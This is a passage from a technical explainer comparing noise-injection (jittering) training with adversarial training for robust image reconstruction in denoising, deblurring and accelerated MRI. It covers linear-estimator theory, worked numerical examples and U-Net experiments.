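and the worst perturbation is e = εUr/‖r‖. Since α is less than 1, this pushes against the signal and along the noise. The squared error becomes (‖r‖ + εα)². The average of ‖r‖ is at most √V(α), so the robust risk is at most the lower bound above, and the two must coincide in the limit. (The paper prints the first term of r as (1 − α)c when it describes the worst perturbation. With that sign, the perturbation would push partly along the signal and could even reduce the error. The proof doesn't depend on this formula.)

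### Finding the matching noise level

Jittering also leads to a scaled projection. Outside the subspace there is only noise, so the best gain there is zero. Inside it, an estimator with common gain α has jittering risk

σ_c²(1 − α)² + α²(ν² + dσ_w²),

where dσ_w² is the energy of the added noise that falls inside the subspace. The minimum is at

α = σ_c² / (σ_c² + ν² + dσ_w²).

As σ_w grows from zero, this factor falls continuously from the standard value towards zero. The robust optimum lies somewhere in that range whenever ε < σ_c and ν > 0, so some noise level must produce it. Corollary 1 gives the level. Setting the two expressions for α equal and solving for the noise energy gives

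dσ_w² = εν( εν + σ_c√(σ_c² + ν² − ε²) ) / (σ_c² − ε²).

As ε approaches σ_c, the required noise grows without limit, because no finite amount of noise makes the best α exactly zero.

For small budgets, the required noise energy is about εν√(σ_c² + ν²)/σ_c. This is proportional to ε, whereas the adversary's energy is ε². The reason is visible when the two risks are written out:

- robust risk = V(α) + 2εα√V(α) + ε²α²
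- jittering risk = V(α) + dσ_w²α²

The middle term of the robust risk comes from aligning the perturbation with the existing error. With random noise this term averages to zero, so the trainer has to compensate by adding more noise. Setting dσ_w² = ε² would make the average squared shift equal to the worst one, as in the previous section, but would not account for the alignment.

Krainovic and colleagues also checked the equivalence numerically. They treated the linear estimator as a one-layer network without a bias term and, at each budget, trained it once adversarially and once with jittering. The robust risks were identical, as the theorem predicts.

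### A worked example

If σ_c = 1, ν = 0.5 and ε = 0.5, the adversary has as much energy, 0.25, as the noise that survives the projection. The numbers in this example are calculated from the formulas and do not come from the paper.

Standard training gives α = 1/1.25 = 0.8. Its standard risk is 0.2² + 0.25 × 0.8² = 0.20, and its robust risk is (0.5 × 0.8 + √0.20)² ≈ 0.718. For the robust optimum, √(σ_c² + ν² − ε²) is 1, so α = (1 − 0.25)/1.25 = 0.6. The standard risk rises to 0.25 and the robust risk falls to (0.3 + 0.5)² = 0.64.

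To reach α = 0.6 by jittering, the trainer needs 1/(1.25 + dσ_w²) = 0.6, so dσ_w² ≈ 0.417, about 1.7 times the adversary's energy. The table shows the effect of other noise levels.

| Added noise energy in the subspace, dσ_w² | α | Standard risk | Robust risk at ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.200 | 0.718 |
| 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.222 | 0.648 |
| 0.417 | 0.60 | 0.250 | 0.640 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.358 | 0.673 |
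| 2 | 0.31 | 0.503 | 0.745 |

The robust risk is quite flat near its minimum, so training with noise that matches the adversary's energy of 0.25 achieves most of the improvement, with a lower standard risk than at the minimum. Noise gives a higher robust risk than no noise only when its energy exceeds about 1.58, nearly four times the best energy.

The jittering risk at the best noise level is 0.25 + 0.417 × 0.36 = 0.40, well below the robust risk of 0.64, so the jittering loss is a much too optimistic estimate of worst-case error.

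The table counts only the noise inside the subspace. With d = 100 and n = 10,000, the whole noise vector has energy 41.7, compared with 0.25 for the adversary, but the projection removes the part outside the subspace.

### The cost in accuracy

Substituting the robust α into V(α) gives the standard risk of the robust optimum:

σ_c²ν² / (σ_c² + ν² − ε²).

At ε = 0 this is the lowest standard risk any linear estimator can have. A budget of ε multiplies that minimum by (σ_c² + ν²)/(σ_c² + ν² − ε²), which is 1.25 in the worked example. The risk rises steadily with the budget and reaches σ_c² when ε = σ_c, where the estimator outputs zero. Jittering at the matching level raises the standard risk by the same factor, because it produces the same matrix.

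The robust optimum improves little on standard training against a weak adversary. With the same signal and noise but a budget of 0.1, it lowers the robust risk from 0.278 to 0.276 and raises the standard risk from 0.200 to 0.202. For small budgets, the decrease in robust risk and the increase in standard risk are approximately equal, so someone who expects only occasional attacks of this size would do better with standard training.

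At a budget of 0.9, the standard estimator's robust risk is 1.36, worse than the risk of 1 from always outputting zero. The robust optimum lowers the robust risk to 0.97, only 3 per cent better than outputting zero. Its standard risk, measured without an attack, is 0.57, almost three times the best possible.

### When the measurement has no noise

Jittering fails to help in one simple case. If ν = 0 and ε < σ_c, the robust risk of αUUᵀ is

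(εα + σ_c(1 − α))² for α between 0 and 1.

This falls as α rises to 1, where it equals ε². Shrinking the output reduces the adversary's effect by ε per unit of α but adds a larger error, σ_c per unit. The best robust estimator is therefore the plain projection, and the matching jittering level is zero.

Any noise the trainer adds raises the robust risk. With σ_c = 1 and ε = 0.5, the plain projection has a robust risk of 0.25. Adding noise with energy 0.417, the best value in the worked example, gives α ≈ 0.71 and a robust risk of about 0.42. Jittering lowers the estimator's gains, which makes it less sensitive to perturbations but also less robust in terms of squared error.

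Without any noise, however, standard training doesn't determine a unique H. Every matrix that returns all signals in the subspace unchanged has zero standard risk, including matrices that amplify perturbations from outside the subspace. For instance, an estimator that adds three times some outside coordinate to one of the signal coordinates would still reconstruct every clean signal perfectly, but its largest gain would be √10 and its robust risk 10ε². A very small amount of jittering rules out such matrices, because the extra gains raise the jittering risk and bring no benefit. The robust risk then approaches ε² as the noise level goes to zero. Any more noise than this makes the result worse.

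This case also shows that the optimal noise level depends on more than the size of the adversary's budget. For ε = 0.5, the optimal noise energy is 0.417 when ν = 0.5 and zero when ν = 0.

### Which assumptions matter

The conference version of the paper states the theorem for all linear estimators, but its proof has a gap. Krainovic and colleagues treat the errors along different axes as independent, although they are generally correlated when H is not symmetric. The theorem is still true for all linear estimators, and can be proved with a short argument that is not in the paper.

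After the reduction to the subspace, replacing H with QHQᵀ for any rotation or reflection Q leaves the robust risk unchanged, because the distributions of the signal and noise and the set of allowed perturbations stay the same. The robust risk is also convex in H, so averaging QHQᵀ over all rotations and reflections gives a matrix at least as good as H. That average is a multiple of the identity, so the best linear estimator is a scaled projection, whether or not we require H to be symmetric.

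The argument works for every d, but the exact formula for α needs d to be large, because the average length of the error is slightly below √V(α) in finite dimensions. The difference is about 1/(4d) of √V(α), or 0.25 per cent at d = 100.

**Linearity.** Theorem 1 compares αUUᵀ only with other linear estimators. But for this signal model, non-linear estimators cannot do better in the limit of large d. The argument is geometric and, again, not in the paper.

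1. In high dimensions, the signal has length close to σ_c and the projected measurement has length close to √(σ_c² + ν²). The angle φ between them satisfies sin φ = ν/√(σ_c² + ν²).
2. The adversary can turn the measurement away from the signal by a further angle θ, with sin θ = ε/√(σ_c² + ν²).
3. By the same averaging over rotations, we can assume that the estimator's output lies along the projected measurement it receives.
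4. The closest point to x on that line is at a distance of σ_c sin(φ + θ), so no estimator can have a robust risk below σ_c² sin²(φ + θ), as long as φ + θ is at most 90 degrees.

That is exactly the robust risk of αUUᵀ. In the worked example, both angles are about 26.6 degrees, and sin²(53.1°) is 0.64. The angles sum to 90 degrees when ε = σ_c, which is where the theorem's output switches to zero.

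The jittering result also holds without restricting the estimator to be linear. Among all functions, the one with the lowest jittering risk returns the mean of the signal given the noisy input. For a Gaussian signal with Gaussian noise, that mean is a linear function of the input, the same scaled projection as before.

**Neural networks.** A network trained by jittering on such data is not guaranteed to be robust, because with finite training data the distance problem from the previous section returns. In the worked example, the projected training inputs have length about √(1.25 + 0.417) ≈ 1.29, while the worst perturbation shortens the measurement to about 1.0. A linear estimator applies the same gain at both lengths, but a network could fit the training inputs perfectly and still behave differently at 1.0.

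Theorem 1 doesn't cover how a network extrapolates or whether training finds the minimum. For linear estimators, jittering adds the same penalty as ordinary weight decay (a penalty on the squared size of the weights), so weight decay also gives the robust optimum. But in the preprint, Krainovic and colleagues report that the corresponding amount of weight decay did not make a U-Net denoiser robust. The exact equivalence between training methods therefore doesn't carry over to networks, and whether jittering itself makes them robust has to be tested by experiment.

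The rotation argument needs a set of perturbations that rotation leaves unchanged, such as an ℓ2 ball. An adversary who may change each pixel by up to a fixed amount chooses from a cube instead. The longest perturbations in the cube point towards its corners, and how much of them remains after projection depends on how the subspace is oriented relative to the pixel axes. The formulas for α and σ_w therefore don't apply to such an adversary.

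Choosing the noise level with Corollary 1 requires knowing the signal energy, the measurement noise, the budget and d. In the worked example, a moderate error in the noise level does little harm. The noise standard deviation could be nearly twice its best value before jittering did worse than standard training. This margin shrinks as the measurement noise decreases, and it is zero when there is no measurement noise. For photographs, there is also no obvious value of d to use in the formula.

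**A single subspace with equal energy in every direction.** The trainer doesn't have to know U in advance, because minimising either risk finds the subspace. This assumes the trainer can minimise the exact expected error. With few examples, the estimated subspace could be wrong. The more restrictive assumption is that all signals share one flat subspace and have the same energy in each of its directions. Photographs don't fit this, since they have far more energy in coarse shapes than in fine detail.

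Unequal energies break the exact match even when the forward operator is the identity. The minimisation in the proof can be repeated with a different signal energy in each direction, if we assume that in high dimensions a single price λ works for all draws. The gain g_i of the robust optimum then equals the gain from standard training with extra noise in direction i, where

extra noise = measurement noise × g_i/(λ − g_i).

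Directions with larger gains need more extra noise. Suppose the budget gives λ = 1.2. A direction with 36 times as much signal energy as measurement noise has a gain of 0.9 and needs extra noise three times as strong as the measurement noise. A direction with 1.7 times as much signal energy as measurement noise has a gain of 0.5 and needs extra noise only 0.7 times as strong. Isotropic noise has the same strength in both directions, so it must be too weak for one or too strong for the other. The same problem arises when the forward operator measures some directions worse than others.

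## Why the result fails when some directions are measured worse than others

Theorem 1 covers denoising, where the measurement captures every direction of the signal at full strength. Blurring and accelerated MRI weaken or remove some directions. Krainovic and colleagues therefore kept the same signal model but allowed a general forward operator A. For most operators, no jittering level gives the best robust estimator they could find, although jittering came close in their simulations.

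In this section, s_i means a singular value of AU rather than A, because the singular values of AU describe what A does to signals in the subspace. The two sets of singular values can differ. In accelerated MRI, for example, A has only the singular values 1 and 0. But if every signal is a multiple of one template, and a quarter of that template's energy lies in the recorded frequencies, the only singular value of AU is 0.5.

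### How much jittering shrinks each direction

Along the axes of AU, the problem splits into d separate measurements, y_i = s_i c_i + z_i. An estimator with gain g_i recovers a fraction s_i g_i of the signal in direction i. Two ratios describe the noise:

- ρ = (d/m) σ_z²/σ_c² is the variance of the measurement noise in one direction, divided by the variance of the signal in one direction.
- τ = dσ_w²/σ_c² is the same ratio for the noise added in training.

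As a fraction of the signal energy in direction i, the jittering risk is

(1 − s_i g_i)² + (ρ + τ) g_i²,

and it is smallest at

g_i = s_i / (s_i² + ρ + τ).

Krainovic and colleagues prove that this is the best linear estimator for the jittering risk. When every s_i is 1, it is the scaled projection from the denoising problem. When the s_i differ, the same noise affects the directions differently. With ρ + τ = 0.25, the estimator recovers 80 per cent of the signal where s_i = 1, 50 per cent where s_i = 0.5, and 4 per cent where s_i = 0.1.

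### The conjectured robust optimum

Krainovic and colleagues give a formula for the robust risk that they believe is correct for large d but do not prove. The derivation starts from Lemma 1 of the previous section, with the penalty on a perturbation written as μ instead of λ.

1. For each draw of signal and noise, Lemma 1 gives the worst-case error as a minimum over μ.
2. Krainovic and colleagues assume that one μ can serve for all draws. The robust risk is then the minimum over μ ≥ g_max² of

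   με² + (σ_c²/d) Σ [(1 − s_i g_i)² + ρg_i²] / (1 − g_i²/μ).

3. For a fixed μ, each gain can be chosen separately. Setting the derivative with respect to g_i to zero gives the quadratic equation

   s_i g_i² − (1 + μs_i² + μρ) g_i + μs_i = 0.

4. The two solutions multiply to μ, so only the smaller one can satisfy g_i² < μ.

The result is Conjecture 1:

g_i = b_i − √(b_i² − μ), where b_i = (1 + μs_i² + μρ) / (2s_i),

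with g_i = 0 in any direction where s_i = 0. Substituting these gains back leaves a convex problem in one variable, which a computer can solve easily. The price μ is the value that minimises

με² + (σ_c²/d) Σ [ ½(1 − μs_i² − μρ) + √( ¼(1 + μs_i² + μρ)² − μs_i² ) ].

The second step is the unproved one. The best multiplier varies from draw to draw, so the true robust risk is an average of many minima, but the formula uses the minimum of the average. Krainovic and colleagues argue that for large d the quantity being averaged is nearly the same for every draw, so swapping the two should make no difference in the limit.

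The exchange uses a single penalty rate for all draws, which corresponds to a slightly stronger adversary. This pooled adversary must keep the average squared length of the perturbations within ε² but can perturb some measurements more than others. Pooling can only help the adversary, so for any linear estimator the formula gives an upper bound on the robust risk. The gains in Conjecture 1 are optimal against the pooled adversary in every dimension. It remains open whether the advantage of pooling disappears as d grows.

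In some cases it certainly does. Suppose the directions fall into a fixed number of groups, with the same s_i throughout each group and many directions in each. By the rotation argument from the previous section, the best estimator has one gain per group. The worst-case error then depends on the draw only through the error energy in each group, and in a large group that energy hardly varies. There is little to gain from moving budget between draws, and the conjecture holds. (The derivation also assumes that the best estimator works along the axes of AU. The averaging argument proves this too, with sign flips in place of rotations.)

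For less regular operators, the evidence for the conjecture is numerical. Krainovic and colleagues trained linear estimators adversarially with d = 50 and n = 100, a signal standard deviation of 1 in each direction of the subspace, and a noise standard deviation of 0.1 per coordinate. They tested two forward operators, one with evenly spaced singular values i/n and one with geometrically decaying singular values 0.7^i. In both cases, adversarial training reached essentially the same robust risk as the conjectured estimator.

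This is fairly strong evidence, because the robust risk is convex in the matrix of a linear estimator, so training can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. The geometric operator is the harder test because only six of its singular values exceed the noise level of 0.1. The averaging that justifies the exchange is therefore over about six useful directions instead of fifty.

### Exact inversion of strong directions, damping of weak ones

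The difference between the two estimators is easiest to see without measurement noise. With ρ = 0, the robust gain is the smaller of 1/s_i and μs_i. Writing s_* for 1/√μ, this means:

- where s_i is at least s_*, the estimator inverts the measurement exactly, with g_i = 1/s_i;
- where s_i is below s_*, it uses the gain s_i/s_*², which falls to zero as s_i does.

Inverting a strong direction exactly adds little robust risk, because the gain 1/s_i is modest and exact inversion leaves no error for the adversary to enlarge. For a weak direction, exact inversion would require a very large gain, so accepting some error is better.

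The threshold s_* depends on the adversary's budget ε. Each direction contributes signal energy (σ_c²/d)s_i² to the measurement. If we add these energies starting from the weakest direction, the direction at which the sum reaches ε² sets s_*. If the total over all directions is below ε², the adversary can cancel a typical measurement completely, and the best estimator outputs zero. In denoising, this happens at ε = σ_c, as in Theorem 1.

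The reciprocals of the gains make the comparison with jittering simple:

- jittering: 1/g_i = s_i + τ/s_i
- robust optimum: 1/g_i = max(s_i, s_*²/s_i)

Jittering adds the two terms, whereas the robust optimum uses only the larger one. With τ = s_*², the two estimators agree closely in very strong and very weak directions, but at s_i = s_* the jittering gain is only half the robust gain. Lowering τ raises that gain, but also the gains in weak directions, which the adversary can exploit.

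### An example with two groups of directions

Suppose there is no measurement noise, σ_c = 1 and ε² = 0.2. Half the directions have s = 1 and the other half have s = 0.5. The numbers below are calculated from the formulas for large d and do not come from the paper.

| Noise added in training | Gain where s = 1 | Gain where s = 0.5 | Standard risk | Robust risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (exact inversion) | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0 | 0.800 |
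| Isotropic, τ = 0.1 | 0.91 | 1.43 | 0.045 | 0.713 |
| Isotropic, τ = 0.32 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.187 | 0.669 |
| Isotropic, τ = 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.373 | 0.711 |
| Weak directions only, τ = 0.39 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.186 | 0.609 |
| Weak directions only, τ = 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.281 | 0.575 |

Exact inversion has no error on clean measurements, but it doubles the length of any perturbation an adversary puts in the weak directions, so its robust risk is 4 × 0.2 = 0.8. Isotropic noise lowers the gain in the weak directions, and the best level, τ near 0.32, reduces the robust risk to about 0.669. This noise level also lowers the gain in the strong directions to 0.76, whereas the robust optimum leaves it at 1.

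The robust optimum has a gain of 1 in the strong directions and 0.5 in the weak ones, and its robust risk is 0.575. Against it, the adversary uses 0.125 of the total squared budget of 0.2 to enlarge the existing error in the weak directions. It uses the remaining 0.075 in the strong directions, where the gain is higher but there is no error to enlarge.

Gaussian noise with τ = 0.75 can produce this optimum if the trainer adds it only to the weak directions. Isotropic noise of the same strength gives the weak directions the same gain, but it also shrinks the strong directions and raises the robust risk to 0.711. So the shortfall comes from the noise being isotropic, not from using random noise against an adversary.

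The robust optimum has a higher standard risk than the best isotropic jittering, 0.281 compared with 0.187. Someone who cares more about standard risk could add less noise, still only in the weak directions. At τ = 0.39, the standard risk is about the same as for the best isotropic level, and the robust risk is lower, at 0.609 compared with 0.669.

### How much noise each direction requires

The right noise level for each direction follows from setting the jittering gain equal to the robust gain. With or without measurement noise, this gives

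τ_i = (1 − s_i g_i) / μ,

where g_i is the robust gain. The noise in each direction should be proportional to the fraction of the signal that the robust estimator leaves unrecovered. In the example μ = 1, the strong directions lose nothing and the weak ones lose three quarters, so the levels are 0 and 0.75.

Isotropic noise is therefore optimal only if the robust estimator loses the same fraction of the signal in every direction it uses. When there is any noise, that requires all the non-zero s_i to be equal. Directions with s_i = 0 don't matter, because both estimators give them a gain of zero. The only other case is a budget so small that exact inversion is the robust optimum, which can only happen without measurement noise. The matching jittering level is then zero. Krainovic and colleagues likewise find that jittering is optimal when the singular values are equal and typically slightly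 suboptimal when they are not.

As argued earlier, shaping the noise to match the adversary's perturbations would require a search for every input. A linear estimator does not need this search because its Jacobian is the same for every input. The adversary still picks a new perturbation for each measurement, but one fixed noise covariance gives the right gains.

Shaped noise has little use for training linear estimators, though, because anyone who knows the s_i and μ well enough to shape the noise can calculate the robust gains directly from a formula. Networks have no such formula, so fixed shaped noise could be more useful for them, but the best shape might vary from input to input.

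### Why the gap was smaller in the simulations

Krainovic and colleagues measured how far jittering falls short of the conjectured optimum for a forward operator with evenly spaced singular values i/n, σ_c² = 1 and σ_z = 0.2. For each perturbation budget, they used the jittering level with the lowest robust risk. The gap was small, and they report that it stayed small relative to the robust risk of the standard estimator across other operators and noise levels.

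This comparison is lenient, because the standard estimator can be very fragile when some singular values are small. In the second set of simulations, with σ_c/√d = 1 and σ_z/√n = 0.1, the standard gain is s/(s² + 0.01), which reaches 5 at s = 0.1. Any method that lowers such gains will remove most of the excess risk. A small gap on this scale shows that jittering is much better than the standard estimator, but the gap could still be a noticeable fraction of the optimal risk.

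Even on this scale, the gap in the two-group example is 0.094, or 12 per cent of the standard estimator's risk, and jittering achieves only 58 per cent of the possible reduction in risk. Two features of the example make the gap large.

The gap between jittering and the robust optimum depends on measurement noise, which the example leaves out. If we add noise with σ_z = 0.2 and d = m, so that ρ = 0.04, the robust risk is about 1.09 for the standard estimator, 0.71 for the best jittering and 0.66 for the optimum. The gap falls to 4 per cent of the standard estimator's risk, and jittering achieves about 90 per cent of the possible reduction. With measurement noise, the robust optimum also shrinks the strong directions a little. It requires noise levels of about 0.11 for the strong directions and 0.60 for the weak ones, instead of 0 and 0.75, so a single level is a better compromise. The standard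 estimator also does worse, because its noisy output contains errors that the adversary can enlarge.

The other feature is the sharp division into two groups. The gap is smaller when the singular values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With no measurement noise and a budget of 32 per cent of the measured signal energy, both as in the example, the best jittering has a robust risk about 9 per cent above the optimum, compared with 16 per cent for the two groups. Many directions now have singular values near the threshold, where the right noise level changes gradually.

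Jittering can be a good approximation when the operator's singular values vary smoothly and the measurements contain some noise. It is less accurate when the measurements are nearly noise-free and the operator measures some directions well and others badly.

### Restricting perturbations to the measurement process

Standard distributionally robust training lets the adversary change the joint distribution of images and measurements, with a penalty that grows the further the data move. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Learned Reconstructions in Inverse Problems* can limit the adversary to changing P(Y|X), the distribution of the measurement for a given image.

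How much freedom this leaves depends on which changes to P(Y|X) the trainer allows:

- In the widest version, the adversary can move each measurement anywhere, as long as the average cost stays within the budget. If the cost is squared distance, this is the pooled-budget adversary from Conjecture 1.
- In a narrower version, the adversary can only choose a noise model, such as Gaussian noise with any covariance up to a set bound, or Poisson noise, which models random photon counts in low-dose CT. The adversary then can't tailor the error to each image.

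The paper's central result is an upper bound on the worst-case risk. For changes to P(Y|X), the bound includes a Tikhonov-type penalty on the Lipschitz constant of the reconstruction map. For a linear estimator this constant is g_max, so the penalty applies to the gain an adversary would use first. Jittering instead penalises the sum of the squared gains. The formula behind Conjecture 1 has a term similar to the bound's penalty, since με² is at least ε²g_max².

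But minimising an upper bound on the risk does not necessarily minimise the risk. A penalty on the largest gain does not directly reduce smaller gains, while the optimum in Conjecture 1 reduces many of those too.

The bound is less conservative than the one for standard distributionally robust training, and the difference grows as the inverse problem becomes better posed. In the linear experiments, the learned estimator was effectively low-rank and cut off at the intrinsic dimension of the data. The paper compares this to truncated singular value decomposition, a classical method that inverts the strongest directions and discards the rest. In the subspace model, the intrinsic dimension is d, so a cut-off there removes the directions that contain only noise. The cut-off doesn't determine how to treat weak directions inside the subspace, which isotropic jittering handles incorrectly.

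The experiments also include deblurring and reconstructing CT images from sinograms, the X-ray projections that a CT scanner records. The paper reports better robustness and stability than with standard distributionally robust training or ordinary squared-error training. The trained models used an approximation to the transport cost that is faster to compute. These comparisons support confining the adversary to the measurement process, but they don't show whether the method would beat well-tuned isotropic noise.

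### The most damaging distribution of perturbations

For classifiers, a formula gives the shape of the most damaging random perturbations. *Adversarial Robustness with Semi-Infinite Constrained Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2021) lets the adversary choose a probability density over perturbations instead of a single perturbation. Robey's doctoral thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2024), restates the result as Proposition 1.3.1.

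The setting is a differentiable classifier f with a bounded loss ℓ and a set Δ of allowed perturbations δ. The density can be different for every input x and label y, and it also depends on the current model. It must have a finite squared integral, which rules out putting all the probability on one point. The proposition gives the optimal density as

max(0, ℓ(f(x + δ), y) − c) / γ,

where c and γ > 0 are constants for each x and y, and the density integrates to 1 over Δ. Perturbations with a loss below c have zero probability. Above c, the density rises in proportion to the excess loss.

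The constant γ controls how spread out the density is. For a given γ, the formula gives the adversary's best density under a limit on the integral of its square. Without a limit, the adversary could concentrate the density more and more tightly around the worst perturbation, so there would usually be no best density.

In an appendix, Robey concludes that the "optimal" noise distribution, meaning the one most damaging to the current model, is neither Gaussian nor isotropic. This doesn't rule out isotropic jittering, because the most damaging noise isn't necessarily the noise that trains the most robust model.

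In the denoising problem of Theorem 1, training with isotropic noise produces the robust optimum exactly. It does so even though applying the same formula to squared error would also give a lopsided density there, because the worst perturbation points along the existing error. In the linear model, isotropic noise fails because the singular values are unequal, and the proposition doesn't cover that cause.

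The appendix also describes a plot in which the perturbations found by the training algorithm resemble a Gaussian with unequal variances along the principal components of the data. A single plot is weak evidence that this pattern holds generally, but if it did, a fixed noise covariance might capture much of the adversary's behaviour, as it does in the linear model.

Sampling from the optimal density also takes a lot of computation. The constants c and γ are unknown in practice, so Robey and colleagues sample from a smoother density proportional to the loss. Each sampling step moves the perturbation along the gradient of the log loss, adds random noise and projects the result back into Δ. As the noise shrinks to zero, the procedure approaches projected gradient ascent. Like adversarial training, it needs a gradient at every step, so it loses the computational savings that make jittering attractive.

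## Networks for denoising, deblurring and MRI trained with noise

The linear analysis predicts that jittering matches adversarial training in denoising and falls somewhat short when the forward operator measures some directions worse than others. A neural network's gains change from input to input, so these predictions need not hold for it. Krainovic and colleagues tested both on U-Nets and found that they held, at least for small networks and the attack they used.

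### Three tasks, three ways of training

For each task, U-Nets were trained in the standard way, with jittering, and adversarially. The photographs came from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, and the knee scans came from fastMRI, a public collection of scanner data.

| | Denoising | Deblurring | Accelerated MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 34,000 colour crops, 128 × 128 pixels | Same crops | About 31,000 single-coil knee slices |
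| Forward operator | Identity | 8 × 8 Gaussian blur, standard deviation 2 pixels | Fourier transform, about a quarter of the frequencies kept |
| Network parameters | 120,000 | 120,000 | 480,000 |
| Largest budget, ε²/E‖Ax‖² | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.03 |

The measurement noise for the photographs had a standard deviation of 0.25 per pixel. The test sets were 2,000 full-size photographs and about 7,000 knee MRI slices. For MRI, the adversary changed the frequency data before an inverse Fourier transform turned it into an image for the network.

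Each budget is a share of the measurement's energy, so its square root gives the perturbation's maximum length relative to the measurement. A budget of 0.3 allows a perturbation 55 per cent as long as a typical noise-free measurement, and a budget of 0.03 allows 17 per cent, both of which are large. In the paper's example images, budgets of 0.03 for denoising, 0.003 for MRI and 0.001 for deblurring were enough to visibly damage the standard networks' output.

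### Robust risk in the three tasks

**Denoising.** Jittering and adversarial training gave indistinguishable robust risk in the plots across the whole range of budgets, though a small difference could fall within the shaded bands, which are 66 per cent confidence intervals. The standard network was already fairly robust on this task, which leaves less room for any method to improve on it.

For deblurring, jittering greatly reduced the robust risk, but adversarial training reduced it further. The standard network was so fragile that the paper plots the risks on a logarithmic scale, marked from 0.1 to 10 per pixel. For denoising, a linear scale marked up to 0.8 was enough.

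The blur explains both the fragility and the gap. A calculation from the kernel shows that stripes repeating every eight pixels keep about a third of their contrast, while stripes repeating every four pixels keep less than 1 per cent. A network would need a gain of more than 100 to restore the finer stripes fully. The blur's singular values are therefore very unequal, and isotropic noise is suboptimal for linear estimators when this is the case.

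In MRI, as in deblurring, the standard network was more sensitive than in denoising, and jittering helped, though less than adversarial training did. The perturbation budgets were ten times smaller than for the photographs, so these results don't show how well jittering would work in MRI against an adversary as strong as the one in the denoising test.

Krainovic and colleagues describe jittering as effective in all three tasks, "in particular relative to the sensitivity of the standard estimator". As in the linear simulations, this comparison is lenient for deblurring and MRI because the standard network is so sensitive to perturbations.

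U-Nets were also trained adversarially for denoising, with perturbation budgets up to 1.5 times the signal energy. They switched to outputting zero when the budget was about equal to the signal energy, as Theorem 1 predicts for linear estimators. This is a good sign that the theorem describes how the robust optimum behaves in image denoising, but it doesn't test whether jittering finds that optimum.

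### Choosing the noise level

For each task, Krainovic and colleagues smoothed the validation risk curves with a moving average, then chose the jittering level for each budget from the grid of trained networks described earlier.

In denoising, the chosen noise levels followed Corollary 1 closely. The formula needs a subspace dimension d, which photographs don't have, and the experiments set it to 32,000 out of a possible 49,152. This choice has little influence on the fit. For small budgets, the predicted σ_w is roughly proportional to d^(−1/4), so setting d to the full 49,152 would lower the prediction by only about a tenth. The agreement is therefore decent evidence for how the formula depends on the budget and the measurement noise, but hardly evidence that photographs occupy 32,000 dimensions.

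The formula also helps to explain why jittering worked despite the distance problem. With d = 32,000 and a budget of 0.3, the predicted noise vector is about 0.9 times as long as the adversary's perturbation if the mean squared pixel value is 1, and about 1.4 times as long if it is 0.25. For the single-output model discussed earlier, which has only one non-zero gain, the ratio was 55.

There is no such formula for the other two tasks, so the levels have to come from a search. For deblurring, the search extended to levels of about 4, compared with about 0.6 for denoising. The measurement noise was 0.25 in both tasks, so the strongest noise added in training for deblurring was about 16 times the measurement noise. The MRI levels were on the order of 10⁻⁵ because of the units of the scanner data, and they do not indicate how strong the noise was.

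### Smoother images, and accuracy compared with what

Jittered networks tended to produce smoother images than adversarially trained ones at large perturbation budgets, most noticeably in deblurring. Krainovic and colleagues measured smoothness by total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. The average over 2,000 deblurred photographs was lower for jittering than for standard or adversarial training.

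Jittering can be expected to cause some smoothing, because the network trains on noisier inputs than it receives at prediction time and still processes those inputs as if they had the training noise level. In denoising with σ_w = 0.5, for example, the total standard deviation during training is √(0.25² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.56, more than twice the real noise level. The network will tend to remove faint texture that it could have kept.

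Despite this, the jittered denoisers had lower standard risk than the adversarially trained ones, and their advantage grew with the perturbation budget. A smooth image can have low squared error because an average of several plausible textures is smooth and usually has a lower expected error than any one of them. But some viewers, such as radiologists, might prefer the sharper image.

It is easy to misread this result, because claims about accuracy use two different baselines:

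- Compared with adversarial training, jittering was more accurate on unperturbed inputs in denoising.
- Compared with standard training, robustness comes at a loss of accuracy. This is the baseline that *SGD Jittering* has in mind when it attributes a "significant accuracy loss" to jittering in the same experiments.

Unlike in the linear model, the two methods produced different functions with similar robust risks. The jittered denoiser has a lower error without an attack and about the same error under attack, so the attack must increase its error more than the other denoiser's.

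### Computation

The earlier figure of 9.7 GPU hours for adversarial training comes from the July 2023 preprint. The conference version reports 12.2 hours for the same colour denoising task. That is about four times the 3.0 hours for jittering or standard training, which matches the N + 1 rule for three ascent steps. All methods used nearly the same amount of memory and trained for roughly 600 epochs (passes through the training data).

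The search for σ_w adds to this computation. With five noise levels, it takes 15 hours, longer than one adversarial training run. For a single network and a single budget, jittering therefore saves computation only if four or fewer levels are enough. For ten budgets, the same five runs replace 122 hours of adversarial training. Corollary 1 makes the search much shorter for denoising, and perhaps unnecessary, so jittering is most effective and needs the least computation for that task. Using more ascent steps would shift the comparison further in favour of jittering.

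### Penalising the Jacobian or the weights directly

Small noise acts mainly as a penalty on ‖J‖_F², so one could add that penalty to the loss instead of training with noise. Krainovic and colleagues tried both this penalty and weight decay on greyscale denoising with a noise standard deviation of 0.2. In the linear model, both methods are exactly equivalent to jittering.

Computing the full Jacobian takes one backward pass per output pixel, or 16,384 passes for a greyscale crop. They instead drew a random vector w from N(0, I) for each image and penalised ‖Jᵀw‖², which takes one backward pass to compute. The average of ‖Jᵀw‖² over w is ‖J‖_F².

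Jacobian regularisation gave about the same robust risk as jittering and adversarial training, with slightly higher standard risk than jittering. Unlike jittering, it did not smooth the images at large perturbation budgets. One likely reason is that the penalty constrains the network's slope only at the training inputs, whereas jittering with strong noise trains the network on much noisier inputs.

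Training with Jacobian regularisation took about four times as long per epoch as jittering and needed about 1.4 times as much memory, because the optimiser has to differentiate through a derivative. This makes it about as slow as adversarial training with three ascent steps. Jacobian regularisation therefore makes sense for someone who wants sharper images than jittering produces, but it gives up most of jittering's computational savings.

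Weight decay did worse than jittering on both robust and standard risk. In the linear model f(y) = Hy, the weights are the entries of the Jacobian, so penalising one penalises the other. In a network with several layers, the Jacobian depends on products of weights, so the two penalties are no longer equivalent.

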